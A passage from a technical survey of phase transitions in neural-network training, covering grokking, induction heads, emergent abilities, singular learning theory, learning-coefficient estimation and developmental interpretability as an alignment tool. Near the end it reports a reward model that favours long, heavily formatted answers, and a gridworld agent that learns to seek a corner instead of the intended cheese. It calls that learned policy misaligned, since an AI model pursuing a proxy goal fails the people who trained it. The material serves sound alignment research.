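This transition is sharp for infinitely large matrices, but it isn't visible in the loss curve because the gap between student and teacher shrinks by the same factor, 1 − η, at every step.

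For a more realistic test, Park and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer to estimate people's ages from photographs, using many combinations of learning rate and initial weight size. Test error was low only in a central region of the map. This alone is weak support, because most practitioners would expect extreme settings to fail. A comparison of networks trained from different random weights was more informative. In the central region, the networks shared many of their strongest directions. When the learning rate was small and the initial weights were large, these directions matched no better than chance. With large learning rates, they mostly reflected the main patterns of variation in the photographs and had little to do with age. The test is qualitative, because Park and colleagues did not calculate where the boundaries for this network should lie.

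### Gradual change behind a sharp curve

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113 computes its answers. The model represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), for a few frequencies w. It combines these into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) using trigonometric identities, then scores each answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct.

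Knowing the mechanism made it possible to track its growth in earlier checkpoints with two measures. The restricted loss keeps only the frequencies the final network uses. The excluded loss removes those frequencies and so measures how well the network does by memorisation alone. The network memorised its training examples in about 1,400 steps. Over the next 8,000 steps it gradually built the trigonometric mechanism, with little visible effect on the test loss. The test loss fell only afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the mechanism on new examples.

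Accuracy makes such a change look even sharper, because it measures only whether the correct answer has the highest score. If the score of the correct answer rises slowly past those of the 112 wrong ones, accuracy stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. An abrupt curve is therefore not evidence that its cause was abrupt. Gradual change in the components is still compatible with a phase transition, since water freezes abruptly even though its particles move smoothly.

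### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. For example, if a story mentions "Mrs Okafor", the head predicts "Okafor" when "Mrs" appears again. Induction heads are a standard example in interpretability research, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses them in three case studies.

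Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that induction heads form during a short window early in training. They measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token (word fragment) of a text than the 50th, which shows how well it uses context. In their larger models, most of this ability appeared between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, together with a bump in the loss curve. One-layer models showed no such change, because the mechanism normally needs one layer to record which word came before each position and another to search those records. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer was enough, one-layer models showed the change too.

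This is good evidence that induction heads cause the improvement, at least in small models. It isn't evidence of a phase transition in the physicist's sense. There is an order parameter, but Olsson and colleagues did not show that the window narrows towards a jump as models grow, and they had no theory that predicted the window. The exact solutions for linear attention described earlier do produce plateaus followed by abrupt drops, but they leave out most of a language model.

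### Abilities that appear with scale

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as arithmetic, on which small language models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent. The control parameter here is the size of the model or the computation used to train it.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of metric creates many of these jumps. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer, and its errors on different digits are independent. The chance that the whole answer is correct is then the tenth power of the accuracy per digit:

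| Accuracy per digit | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model's steady improvement at getting each digit of an arithmetic answer right looks like a sudden ability if the test gives no credit for partly correct answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two metrics, both of which score answers as either right or wrong. When they rescored arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, the jump mostly disappeared. They also created apparent jumps in image models by choosing strict metrics.

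The argument is convincing for these cases but has limits. Wei pointed out in response that people often need the whole answer to be right, so the jump can matter even if its cause is gradual. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues plotted scores against a model's training loss instead of its size. On some tests, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level, even under continuous metrics.

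Later work on random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's initial weights and data order, complicates both positions. Rosie Zhao, Naomi Saphra and colleagues reported in 2025 that, on some tasks, models of the same size split into a group that learns the ability and a group that doesn't, depending on the seed. The share of successful seeds rises gradually as models grow, so a study that trains one model of each size may see a sudden jump whose position depends partly on luck. Zhao and colleagues found the same two groups under continuous measures of loss, so the choice of metric can't fully explain such jumps. A first-order transition in a system of finite size would also produce two separate groups of outcomes, but nobody seems to have carried out the rest of the checklist for a language model's abilities.

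### Forecasts and warnings

Theorists can calculate a transition in advance when they know the task and can solve the model, as Rubin and Park and their colleagues did. For grokking, one completed run is usually enough to forecast how the delay will change with the learning rate or weight decay. Jamming theory gives only a loose bound on where the transition occurs. Researchers recognised induction heads and most sudden abilities only after they appeared. The progress measures for grokking also relied on hindsight, because Nanda and colleagues needed the fully trained network to know which frequencies to track. The same measures could give a warning in a later run if the network learned a similar mechanism.

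No theory in this section can predict that a particular ability is about to appear in a large language model. Individual abilities can change abruptly even while the average loss falls smoothly. In 2024, however, experiments by Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that when small models were fine-tuned on a task, the ability appeared at a smaller scale. They could use the size of this shift to forecast when the ability would appear in models that had not been fine-tuned, trained with up to four times as much computation.

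Evaluators can also look for rare successes. A model that solves a task once in a thousand attempts has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, the same score as a model with no ability. About 3,000 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success.

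## Singular learning theory

Most theories of phases describe the state a system settles into, and singular learning theory (SLT) does this for Bayesian learning. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe began developing it around 2001. A Bayesian learner has no single set of weights. It gives every possible setting w a probability and revises these probabilities as examples arrive. After n examples, the probability of w is proportional to

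φ(w) e^(−nL(w))

where L(w) is the average loss on the examples and φ(w) is the prior, the probability before any data. These revised probabilities form the posterior. It has the form of a Boltzmann distribution with the loss as energy and 1/n as temperature, so a Bayesian learner cools as its data grow. Here the Boltzmann form holds by definition, whereas for SGD it was a claim with little support.

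### Why neural networks are singular

A model is regular if different parameter settings always give different predictions and every small change in the parameters shifts the predictions by a proportional amount. A straight line with an adjustable slope and intercept is regular. Models that fail either condition are singular, and neural networks fail both. For example, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's predictions unchanged. If a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the predictions. This second kind of freedom exists only at some weight settings, so some solutions are more singular than others.

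Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, illustrate the idea with two parameters, u and v, whose loss above the minimum is

K(u, v) = (u + v)²

The settings (u, v) = (0, 0) and (3, −3) are equally good. The data determine the sum of u and v but not their difference, so the two parameters count as one.

Watanabe's measure of this is the learning coefficient, λ. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

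V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. In the example, the loss is below ε when u + v lies between −√ε and √ε. That region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. In a regular model with d parameters, the region is an ellipsoid whose width is proportional to √ε in all d directions, so λ = d/2. The local learning coefficient, or LLC, is the same exponent measured in a small neighbourhood of one solution.

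| Loss above the minimum | λ | Share of the area left when ε falls 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 1 | 1/10,000 |
| (u + v)² | 1/2 | 1/100 |
| u²v⁴ | 1/4 | 1/10 |

A low λ means that good weight settings remain plentiful even when the permitted error is small. λ is also the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the permitted error halves.

Calculating λ exactly is hard because it generally requires a technique from algebraic geometry called resolution of singularities. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi derived λ for linear networks of any depth. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that works for any polynomial in two parameters. Ordinary deep networks have nonlinear units and far more than two parameters, so researchers have to estimate their λ.

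### The free-energy formula

The free energy of a region of weight space is

F = −log ∫ φ(w) e^(−nL(w)) dw

with the integral taken over that region. The lower the free energy, the more of the posterior probability the region holds.

A rough argument gives its value. The factor e^(−nL) is close to its maximum only where the loss is within about 1/n of the region's minimum, L*. By the volume law, such settings occupy a volume proportional to n^(−λ). The integral is therefore roughly e^(−nL*) × n^(−λ), and taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's formula:

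F ≈ nL* + λ log n

The first term penalises a poor fit and the second penalises complexity. Watanabe also proved that a Bayesian learner's expected loss on new data exceeds the minimum by about λ/n. A network with a million weights and a λ of 1,000 would therefore generalise like a regular model with 2,000 parameters.

Because nL* grows faster than λ log n, the balance between two solutions changes with the amount of data. Suppose solution B has a loss 0.001 lower than solution A, but a λ that is 10 higher. The posterior switches from A to B when

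0.001 n = 10 log n

which happens near n = 117,000 (with natural logarithms). At 110,000 examples, the formula still favours A by about 440 to 1. At 125,000 it favours B by about 2,100 to 1. Only the ratio of the two differences sets the location of the switch, but a larger difference in λ makes it sharper relative to n. The formula also leaves out terms that don't grow with n, and in small problems these can matter a good deal.

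### Measuring λ by heating the network

In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) devised a way to estimate λ in large networks. The method builds on the equipartition theorem. At temperature T, a direction in which the loss is quadratic adds T/2 to the average loss, a direction in which it rises as the fourth power adds T/4, and a flat direction adds nothing. These directions contribute 1/2, 1/4 and 0 to λ, so the average extra loss is λT. Furman and Lau (2024) point out in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that, in physical terms, λ is the network's specific heat at low temperature.

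The procedure is:

1. Take the trained weights w* and compute their loss on the n training examples.
2. Set the temperature to T = (log n)/n, the value for which Watanabe proved that the estimate becomes unbiased as n grows.
3. Starting from w*, take a small step down the gradient of a random batch, add a pull back towards w*, and add Gaussian noise. Repeat this thousands of times. The method is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD.
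4. Discard the early steps, before the loss has levelled off, and average the loss over the rest.
5. Subtract the loss at w* and divide by T.

With 100,000 examples, T is about 0.000115. If the loss at w* is 0.100 and the average loss during sampling is 0.110, the estimate of λ is about 87.

Researchers have to choose the step size, the strength of the pull (γ), the batch size and the number of steps. Lau and colleagues found that the step size matters most. If it is too small, the sampler doesn't spread out far enough and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or the run diverges. With a weak pull, the weights may move to a region of lower loss than w*, which can give a negative λ. With a very strong pull, the loss has little effect on the sampler, so the estimate mostly reflects the pull.

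### Checks against known values

Deep linear networks can be used to test estimates of λ because their true λ is known. Lau and colleagues randomly generated over 500 of these networks, with about a thousand to 100 million parameters, and found that the estimates followed Aoyagi's values closely across the whole range. They needed a smaller step size for the larger networks. In a small ReLU network, whose true λ is unknown, Furman and Lau found that SGLD agreed almost exactly with a slower sampler that uses the full gradient. Batch noise is therefore an unlikely source of error there, though the two samplers could share other errors.

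The test on linear networks was flawed because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest λ among all the perfect solutions, and a randomly generated solution may have a higher one. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) therefore built solutions whose own λ they could calculate, and compared five samplers on them. Plain SGLD gave accurate averages only at step sizes where a significant fraction of its runs diverged. Its estimates were accurate at typical solutions but too low at the most singular ones. A version that rescales each step, as the optimizer RMSProp does, worked over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked pairs of solutions correctly.

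No theorem guarantees that SGLD will work here. Proofs that it converges generally assume that the gradient doesn't grow too quickly far from the minimum, and Hitchcock and Hoogland showed that deep linear networks violate the usual versions of that assumption. They describe why the sampler works as an open theoretical problem. In a small transformer, plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values with no obvious warning, while the rescaled version failed visibly when its step size was too large.

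A formula from Ji and colleagues shows how much the answer can depend on the settings. If the loss is exactly quadratic, a direction with curvature μ contributes

½ × μ/(μ + γT)

to the estimate. A direction much steeper than γT counts as one half and a much shallower one counts as almost nothing, so changing γ changes which directions count. In a language model with a billion parameters, they found that the standard pull let each weight move by several times its own size, which altered the model's predictions. A pull strong enough to preserve the predictions left the sampler measuring only the pull. Estimates at that scale therefore need a check on how far the weights moved, and nobody should read much into the absolute number.

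### Polygons in a toy model

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the free-energy formula on a network small enough to sample thoroughly. The network is trained to compress six features into two numbers and reconstruct them, with only one feature active at a time. It represents each feature by an arrow in a plane, and in some of its good solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A 5-gon represents five features this way and omits the sixth, while a 6-gon represents all six.

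The network has 12 weights and 6 biases, so a regular model of the same size would have λ = 9. Rotating a polygon doesn't change the loss, so the 6-gon has 17 constrained directions. The 5-gon also leaves the two weights and the bias of the ignored feature free to vary.

| Solution | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| 6-gon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

With these values, the two main terms of the formula predict a switch from 5-gon to 6-gon near n = 445. Chen and colleagues added a constant for the prior, which favours small weights and therefore the 5-gon, and this raised the prediction to 601. They then sampled the posterior at many values of n, with ten datasets for each, and saw the switch between 600 and 700.

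This is a good result for a formula with nothing fitted to the posterior samples. It is also more accurate than the same calculation with both polygons penalized for all 18 parameters, which predicts a switch near 134. But the constant moved the prediction by about a third, and Chen and colleagues say that such terms are not well understood. The values of λ also came from counting free directions, so the test doesn't cover the more complicated singularities for which Watanabe needed algebraic geometry.

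Chen and colleagues call this kind of change, in which the posterior moves from one region to another as n grows, a Bayesian transition. They distinguish it from a dynamical transition, in which a training run moves from one plateau to another while n stays fixed. When they trained the same network with SGD on 1,000 examples, its plateaus matched the polygons and related solutions they had already classified. The estimated λ jumped upwards at each drop in the loss.

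However, they never saw SGD move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, the one switch they had predicted and confirmed in the posterior. With 1,000 examples, their formula makes the 6-gon about 1,700 times as probable as the 5-gon. They suggest that the move may be possible but very unlikely at any given step. An optimizer has to find a path to a distant region, whereas a Bayesian learner can shift its probability there as soon as the data favour it.

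They propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, under which the posterior makes the same switch at some n whenever training jumps between two solutions. Their analysis supported this for most of the jumps they saw and was inconclusive for two. But the hypothesis is fairly easy to satisfy. If the constants are ignored, the formula gives a switching point for every jump that lowers the loss and raises λ, and many theories of learning, including the saddle-to-saddle account, would predict such jumps. The free-energy formula also doesn't include training time, whereas the exact solutions for deep linear networks give the time of each step.

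### Does free energy set the pace?

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to predict the timing of grokking by adapting the Arrhenius law from chemistry, under which a reaction slows exponentially as its energy barrier rises. In Lakkapragada's version, the time between memorising the training data and grokking grows exponentially with the drop in free energy between the two states.

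The first test used 500 small networks that learned addition modulo 53 from 40% of the possible sums. Among the 168 that grokked, the logarithm of the delay had a negative slope against the change in free energy, but the fit had a low R². Lakkapragada counts the negative slope as consistent with the hypothesis. It matches the hypothesis as stated in words, but the formula in the paper implies a positive slope. The second test used 60 toy models of superposition. The slope was positive but turned negative under a different method of detecting transitions, so Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive.

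Better measurements might not make the idea work. In chemistry, the rate of a reaction depends on the height of the energy barrier between two states, and the energy difference between them doesn't determine that height. A ball in a shallow hollow near a cliff may stay there for a long time, however far it would fall. Lakkapragada lists estimating the barrier as future work.

### λ and the difficulty of a task

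The same paper measured how λ changes as a task gets harder. One experiment used linear networks with 100 inputs and 100 outputs that pass through a layer of r neurons. Counting free directions gives

λ = ½ r(200 − r) = 100r − 0.5r²

The estimates followed a curve of the shape the theory had predicted, with terms 87.3r − 0.43r², but both coefficients were 13–14% too small. In nonlinear autoencoders, which compress their input and reconstruct it, the estimated λ rose almost perfectly linearly with the dimension of the data (R² = 0.998), a relationship no theory had predicted.

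The largest departure came from the simplest model, polynomials of degree up to about 1,000 that Lakkapragada fitted to 500 points. A polynomial is a regular model, so λ should be about half its degree, yet the estimates were lower, especially when the inputs came from a narrow interval. The paper wrongly attributes this to singularities created by the narrow interval, on the grounds that different polynomials can agree on it. Two polynomials that agree on a whole interval agree everywhere.

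A better explanation is that the loss curves too little in some directions for those directions to affect the estimate. If x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, then x²⁰ is at most about a millionth, and the loss has a curvature of less than 10⁻¹³ in the direction of the coefficient of x²⁰. With 500 examples and the pull used in this experiment, γT is about 0.012. By the formula from Ji and colleagues, this direction contributes almost nothing to the estimate, although it would contribute one half in the limit of infinite data. Above degree 500, there are also more coefficients than data points, so the data don't constrain some directions at all. An estimate of λ from finite data can therefore be far from the λ in Watanabe's theorems, even if the sampler works perfectly.

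### A theory of posteriors, applied to optimizers

Watanabe's theorems concern a Bayesian posterior as the amount of data goes to infinity, whereas training follows a single path through weight space, usually on a fixed dataset. In the LessWrong post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse (2023) argued that SLT therefore does little to explain why neural networks do well on new data. The long discussion under the post clarified where the two sides disagree.

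One dispute was over whether the infinite-data limit is useful. The mathematician Daniel Murfet, who worked on both the LLC estimator and the polygon study, replied that this is an empirical question and that the formula had worked surprisingly well at small n in the toy model. It did, though that model has only 18 parameters. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, an essay, accepts the theorems but warns that in high-dimensional models the error at finite n could be enormous, perhaps exponentially large in the number of parameters. It adds that the exact formula requires exact singularities. A nearly flat direction looks free at small n and constrained at large n, as the polynomials illustrate.

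Skalse's main complaint was that λ measures how easily a particular model can represent a function, which need not have anything to do with whether the function is simple. Lau and colleagues agree, and give an example with one parameter w between 0 and 1:

f(x) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

Let f₁ be a simple function, such as f₁(x) = x, and f₂ a random lookup table. Near w = 0, where the model computes the lookup table, the loss grows only as w¹⁶, so λ = 1/16. Near w = 1, where it computes the simple function, λ = 1/2. The lookup table therefore has the lower λ, even though it is the more complex function. Real networks presumably don't behave like this, and Skalse expects low λ and simplicity to go together in them, but SLT alone doesn't show that they do.

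Murfet largely conceded the point. He thinks SLT comes close to explaining how a model with far more parameters than data can generalise at all, but does not explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on real data. He wrote that SLT is "not yet a theory of deep learning" and that its value for now lies in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure. The gap between a posterior and an optimizer matters even more for that purpose.

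The best evidence that the gap between SGD and Bayesian learning is small comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). For many functions that fit the training data perfectly, it compares how often SGD ends up at the function with the function's posterior probability. The two correlated well across several standard networks and datasets. The paper concludes that, to a first approximation, SGD behaves like a Bayesian learner, with smaller differences that depend on the optimizer. But the comparison only covers where training ends, and a theory of transitions during training needs evidence about the order of the stages before that.

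When Lau and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave a lower estimated λ and better test accuracy. This fits the idea that noisier training favours more singular solutions, but it is only a correlation, and the network's true λ is unknown.

Theorists have begun to study why this happens. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) shows that random motion near a set of perfect solutions drifts towards the set's more singular parts, and that the pull grows without limit as the motion nears them. The analysis keeps the dataset fixed, as real training does, but it covers SGLD rather than ordinary SGD, whose noise is uneven. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) models SGD as diffusion through a fractal landscape whose properties depend on the LLC. It points out that an earlier attempt to treat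 SGD as Bayesian sampling assumed quadratic minima, which singular models don't have.

Grokking is harder to explain if SGD is equated with Bayesian sampling. The dataset stays the same size, so the posterior doesn't change, yet the network moves from memorising to generalising. One commenter on Skalse's post argued that networks which sometimes memorise and sometimes generalise can't be understood without separating SGD from Bayesian sampling. Skalse replied that a memorising solution also has some posterior probability, so training should sometimes find it, and asked whether it turns up more often than the posterior implies. Researchers could measure this in modular addition by comparing how often trained networks memorise with the posterior probability of memorising solutions. However, the sampler would have to move between the two kinds of solution, and the one used to estimate the LLC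 stays close to a single solution.

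## Developmental interpretability as an alignment tool

Developmental interpretability is the study of how a network's internal structure forms during training. It aims to detect when and where new structure appears and trace it to the data responsible, so that researchers can notice or prevent the formation of unwanted goals and abilities. Most of its tools, especially the local learning coefficient (LLC), come from singular learning theory. The LLC estimates how many directions in weight space the data constrain.

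### The case for watching training

Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and others set out the developmental interpretability programme in 2023. They hoped that structure forms in a limited number of transitions, each of which changes only part of the network. If so, researchers could find the transitions and study them one at a time, rather than having to make sense of all the weights of a finished network at once. The group founded a research organisation, Timaeus, to pursue the idea.

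Developers shape a model's behaviour only indirectly, through data and rewards. Two models can pass the same tests with different algorithms, then act differently in situations the tests did not cover. Murfet and his collaborators think the geometry of the loss can distinguish such models, because an algorithm determines which changes to the weights do not raise the loss. This hypothesis, which they call structural Bayesianism, goes well beyond what Watanabe's theorems prove.

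Simon and colleagues see the programme as using different tools to pursue the same goal as learning mechanics. Researchers from Timaeus have since joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team to form Resolution, whose founders include Murfet, Hoogland and the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving. The organisation is betting that theory will make alignment research easier to automate, because a proof can identify promising directions faster than many experiments can. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes the goal as "semiautomated alignment theory and empirics", so singular learning theory is now one part of a larger plan.

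### Stages in a small transformer

Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and estimated its LLC throughout the 50,000 training steps. They divided the run into five stages at plateaus in the LLC curve and examined what the model learned in each. It first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then longer common phrases. It then developed heads that attend to the previous token, followed by induction heads. They also trained transformers to infer a linear rule from examples. In some stages of those runs, the LLC fell while the loss was still improving, so a model can become less complex as it learns.

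The match with induction heads is meaningful because other researchers had already described how those heads form. The rest of the evidence is weaker because Hoogland and colleagues drew the boundaries first and looked for changes afterwards. Given enough measures of behaviour, at least one will change in almost any stretch of training.

An LLC for the whole model also cannot show which part changed. In 2025 George Wang and colleagues therefore estimated the LLC of one attention head at a time, with all other weights frozen. As Barez and colleagues recount, the heads' LLC curves gradually separated during training, and heads with the same role ended up with curves of similar height and shape. Heads with high LLCs tended to memorise common word combinations, while those with low LLCs followed simple rules such as induction or bracket matching.

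Wang's group also estimated each head's LLC on selected kinds of text. On computer code, disturbing the memorising heads in the second layer raised the loss much less than disturbing the induction heads. They used the method to find a previously undescribed circuit for common word combinations, without specifying in advance what kind of head to look for. This is probably the best evidence that the LLC can help with discovery, but it comes from the same tiny model.

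### Susceptibilities

To connect structure with data, Garrett Baker and colleagues borrowed another idea from physics. A magnet's susceptibility measures how much its magnetisation changes when someone applies a weak magnetic field. In a network, the "field" is a small increase in the weight of one training example, and the response is the change in some measured quantity φ, such as the loss that results from varying a single attention head. Physicists can calculate the response to a weak field from a system's natural fluctuations, and the same result holds for the Bayesian posterior:

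χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Here ℓ is the loss on the example, L is the average loss, and the covariance is over weight settings that the LLC sampler visits around the trained network.

Suppose the sampler visits only two settings, equally often. In the first, φ is 2 and the example's loss is 0.1 above average. In the second, φ is 4 and the example's loss is 0.1 below average. The covariance between φ and the loss is −0.1, so χ is 0.1. Giving the example more weight makes the sampler visit the second setting more often, because that setting fits the example better, so the average φ rises. If the change in weight is small, researchers can estimate this rise from χ without retraining the network.

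Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for all 16 heads of the 3-million-parameter model across many tokens. One of the main patterns in the results linked repeated phrases to the induction heads. In 2026 Andrew Gordon and colleagues grouped tokens by their susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model. About half of the groups matched features that sparse autoencoders, a different interpretability method, had found in a larger Pythia model. This suggests that susceptibilities pick up real structure, though the other half of the groups remain unexplained.

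An example's influence can also change during training. Jin Hwa Lee and colleagues predicted in 2025 that it should peak or reverse sign at transitions between stages. They confirmed this in a toy model that learns a hierarchy of categories, and saw similar changes in language models around known stages. If the result holds more widely, anyone tracing an unwanted behaviour to its training data will need to measure influence when the behaviour formed, because measurements on the finished model could be misleading.

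Einar Urdshals and colleagues estimated the LLC of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with higher estimates were harder to compress, as the theory predicts. This supports using the LLC to measure a whole model's complexity but does not show that researchers can use it to locate a particular ability.

### Choosing what a network learns

If researchers know how each example affects a network's structure, they can try to run the calculation backwards. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, start from

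dμ = χ dh

where dh is a list of small changes in the weights of training examples and dμ the resulting changes in the measured quantities. They choose the dμ they want and solve for the smallest dh that should produce it.

The first test, on the model with induction heads, multiplied the training weight of the tokens most strongly linked to those heads by 0, 1, 2 or 4, with four models trained at each setting. Removing the tokens from the loss almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Extra weight made the heads form earlier, and models with a fourfold weight often had three of them instead of the usual one or two. The result is clear but not very surprising, since induction heads copy repeated phrases and removing repetition could be expected to suppress them.

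In the second test, whose result was harder to predict, small transformers had to decide whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. Every training example was consistent with two rules, proper nesting and the simpler rule of counting equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The training data contained no strings like "))((", which passes the count but is not nested. On such strings, networks that had learned nesting scored near 100% and those that had learned counting scored near zero.

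When both solutions fit the data perfectly, the free-energy formula favours the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore used susceptibilities to find training strings that should raise the LLC of one solution but not the other, then trained 100 networks on each version of the data:

| Training data | Expected shift | Mean score on distinguishing strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 31% |
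| More "almost nested" strings | Towards counting | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" strings | Towards nesting | 50% |

Both shifts went in the predicted direction, and the added strings did not show which rule was right. The first shift also had the predicted cause, since the LLC rose for the nesting solution and hardly changed for the counting solution. In the second, the LLC of the counting solution should have risen, but it fell for both solutions, and more for nesting. The theory therefore predicted the direction of the second shift but not its cause, perhaps because the calculation assumes infinitesimal changes and adding many strings is too large a change.

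In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training. Such models often prefer long, heavily formatted answers. The researchers estimated how each of 74,508 training comparisons affected the model's loss on the RM-Bench benchmark. A question in this benchmark is "hard" if the wrong answer has the more impressive style and "easy" if the right answer does. They then reweighted the data to improve the hard score at the expense of the easy one, and retrained the model.

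Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard questions and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy ones. For ordinary chat, both scores were about 66%, so style no longer helped or hurt the model. Almost nothing changed on programming questions. A simpler rule that reweighted comparisons by length alone overcorrected and reduced performance much more on a second benchmark.

The reweighting also made the model much worse at recognising that a harmless question deserves an answer, and its score on the easy version of that test fell by 44 percentage points. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to 2,112 comparisons in which a long answer had beaten a short refusal. Restoring the normal weight of those comparisons reduced the drop to 13 points without harming the main result. Being able to find and repair a fault this way is an advantage over methods that only adjust the finished model.

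The experiment is less convincing as a test of developmental interpretability, though. The researchers targeted benchmark losses and did not try to build or remove any internal mechanism. They used the same benchmark to choose the target and to measure success, and they consulted the second benchmark when choosing settings. The changes were also far larger than the linear theory allows. About 5% of comparisons received negative weights, which the researchers handled by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. Influence functions, which are older methods, also estimate the effect of single examples, so a direct comparison with them would show whether the sampling adds anything.

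### A comparison with a known circuit

In November 2026, Ji and colleagues carried out the most demanding test so far, asking whether the geometry of the loss agrees with what interventions reveal about a language model's mechanism. They used Pythia-1B, which has 154 public training checkpoints, and a task in which the model must supply the right closing bracket for a nested sequence. They measured all 144 of the model's components: 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs (the blocks that process each position separately).

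They first found the circuit without using geometry, by removing and restoring components. They identified 26 that mattered, arranged in five stages. The circuit encodes each bracket, tracks which brackets are open, reads off the type needed next, converts it into a closing bracket and adjusts the final prediction. To check this account, they deleted the part of the model's activity that appeared to store the open brackets. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61% to 15%, whereas deleting random activity of the same size barely affected it.

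At every checkpoint they then measured each component's curvature (how quickly the model's predictions change as the component's weights change) and its causal effect (how much the predictions change without the component's output). Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in the two measures had a median rank correlation of 0.51, after they controlled for overall loss, weight size and training step. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of changes always had the same order.

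Curvature mostly reflects when the model as a whole is changing and is much less informative about which part is responsible. The correlation was 0.51 with each component's own causal history, 0.50 when Ji and colleagues substituted the median component's history, and 0.26 when they substituted the history of another component chosen at random. Curvature does contain some local information, since 82% of components matched their own history better than these substitutes.

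A measure closer to the LLC counts the directions with substantial curvature instead of adding up all the curvature. This count was more specific to each component, with a correlation of 0.40 for a component's own history and 0.13 for the median one. It worked for the 118 components outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly at all for the 26 inside it (0.09). The paper's explanation is that a circuit component grows stronger along directions that the data already constrain, so the number of constrained directions need not change. An alarm based on the count could therefore miss the growth of the mechanism it is meant to detect.

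In the same experiment, the LLC estimate for Pythia-1B added little to ordinary curvature, as long as the weights stayed close enough to their trained values to preserve the predictions. In theory, the LLC also accounts for directions in which the loss rises as a fourth or higher power, but the correction for such effects was typically 0.03% of the estimate. A researcher could have calculated nearly the same number from curvature alone, without a sampler. Singular learning theory still suggests counting directions rather than adding up their curvature, and the two summaries behave differently. But the count kept rising as the researchers lowered the sampling temperature, so no single number could be called the model's LLC.

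The standard sampler moves the weights much further, so its estimate reflects more than curvature. Most of the extra signal was again a trend shared by the whole model, but the long-range estimate also partly tracked the model's learning of how far back the last open bracket was (a correlation of 0.46), which no local measure did. The study covers one model and one artificial task. For brackets in natural text, the agreement between geometry and causal effect at the final checkpoint fell from 0.64 to 0.16.

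### Abrupt changes in agents and fine-tuned models

A developer worried about unwanted goals will want to know whether reinforcement learning, which trains an agent through rewards, also proceeds in stages. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the free-energy formula to this case. Regret, the gap between an agent's average reward and the best possible one, takes the place of the loss. A simple policy with regret δG higher than a better one, but an LLC δλ lower, should be preferred until the number of episodes n satisfies

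n / log n = δλ / δG

Researchers trained networks to move a mouse to a piece of cheese in an 11 × 11 grid. In 40% of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. Most runs passed through three policies. The mouse first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner and collected the cheese if it was on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. Across 25 networks, the mean estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC) was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

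If training stops in the second phase, the mouse has learned to seek the corner, although its designer wanted it to seek cheese. Elliott and colleagues argue that a misaligned policy can survive because it is simpler than the intended one. With the LLC difference of about 203 that they measured and an invented regret gap of 0.05, the formula would favour the corner-seeking policy for about the first 43,000 episodes.

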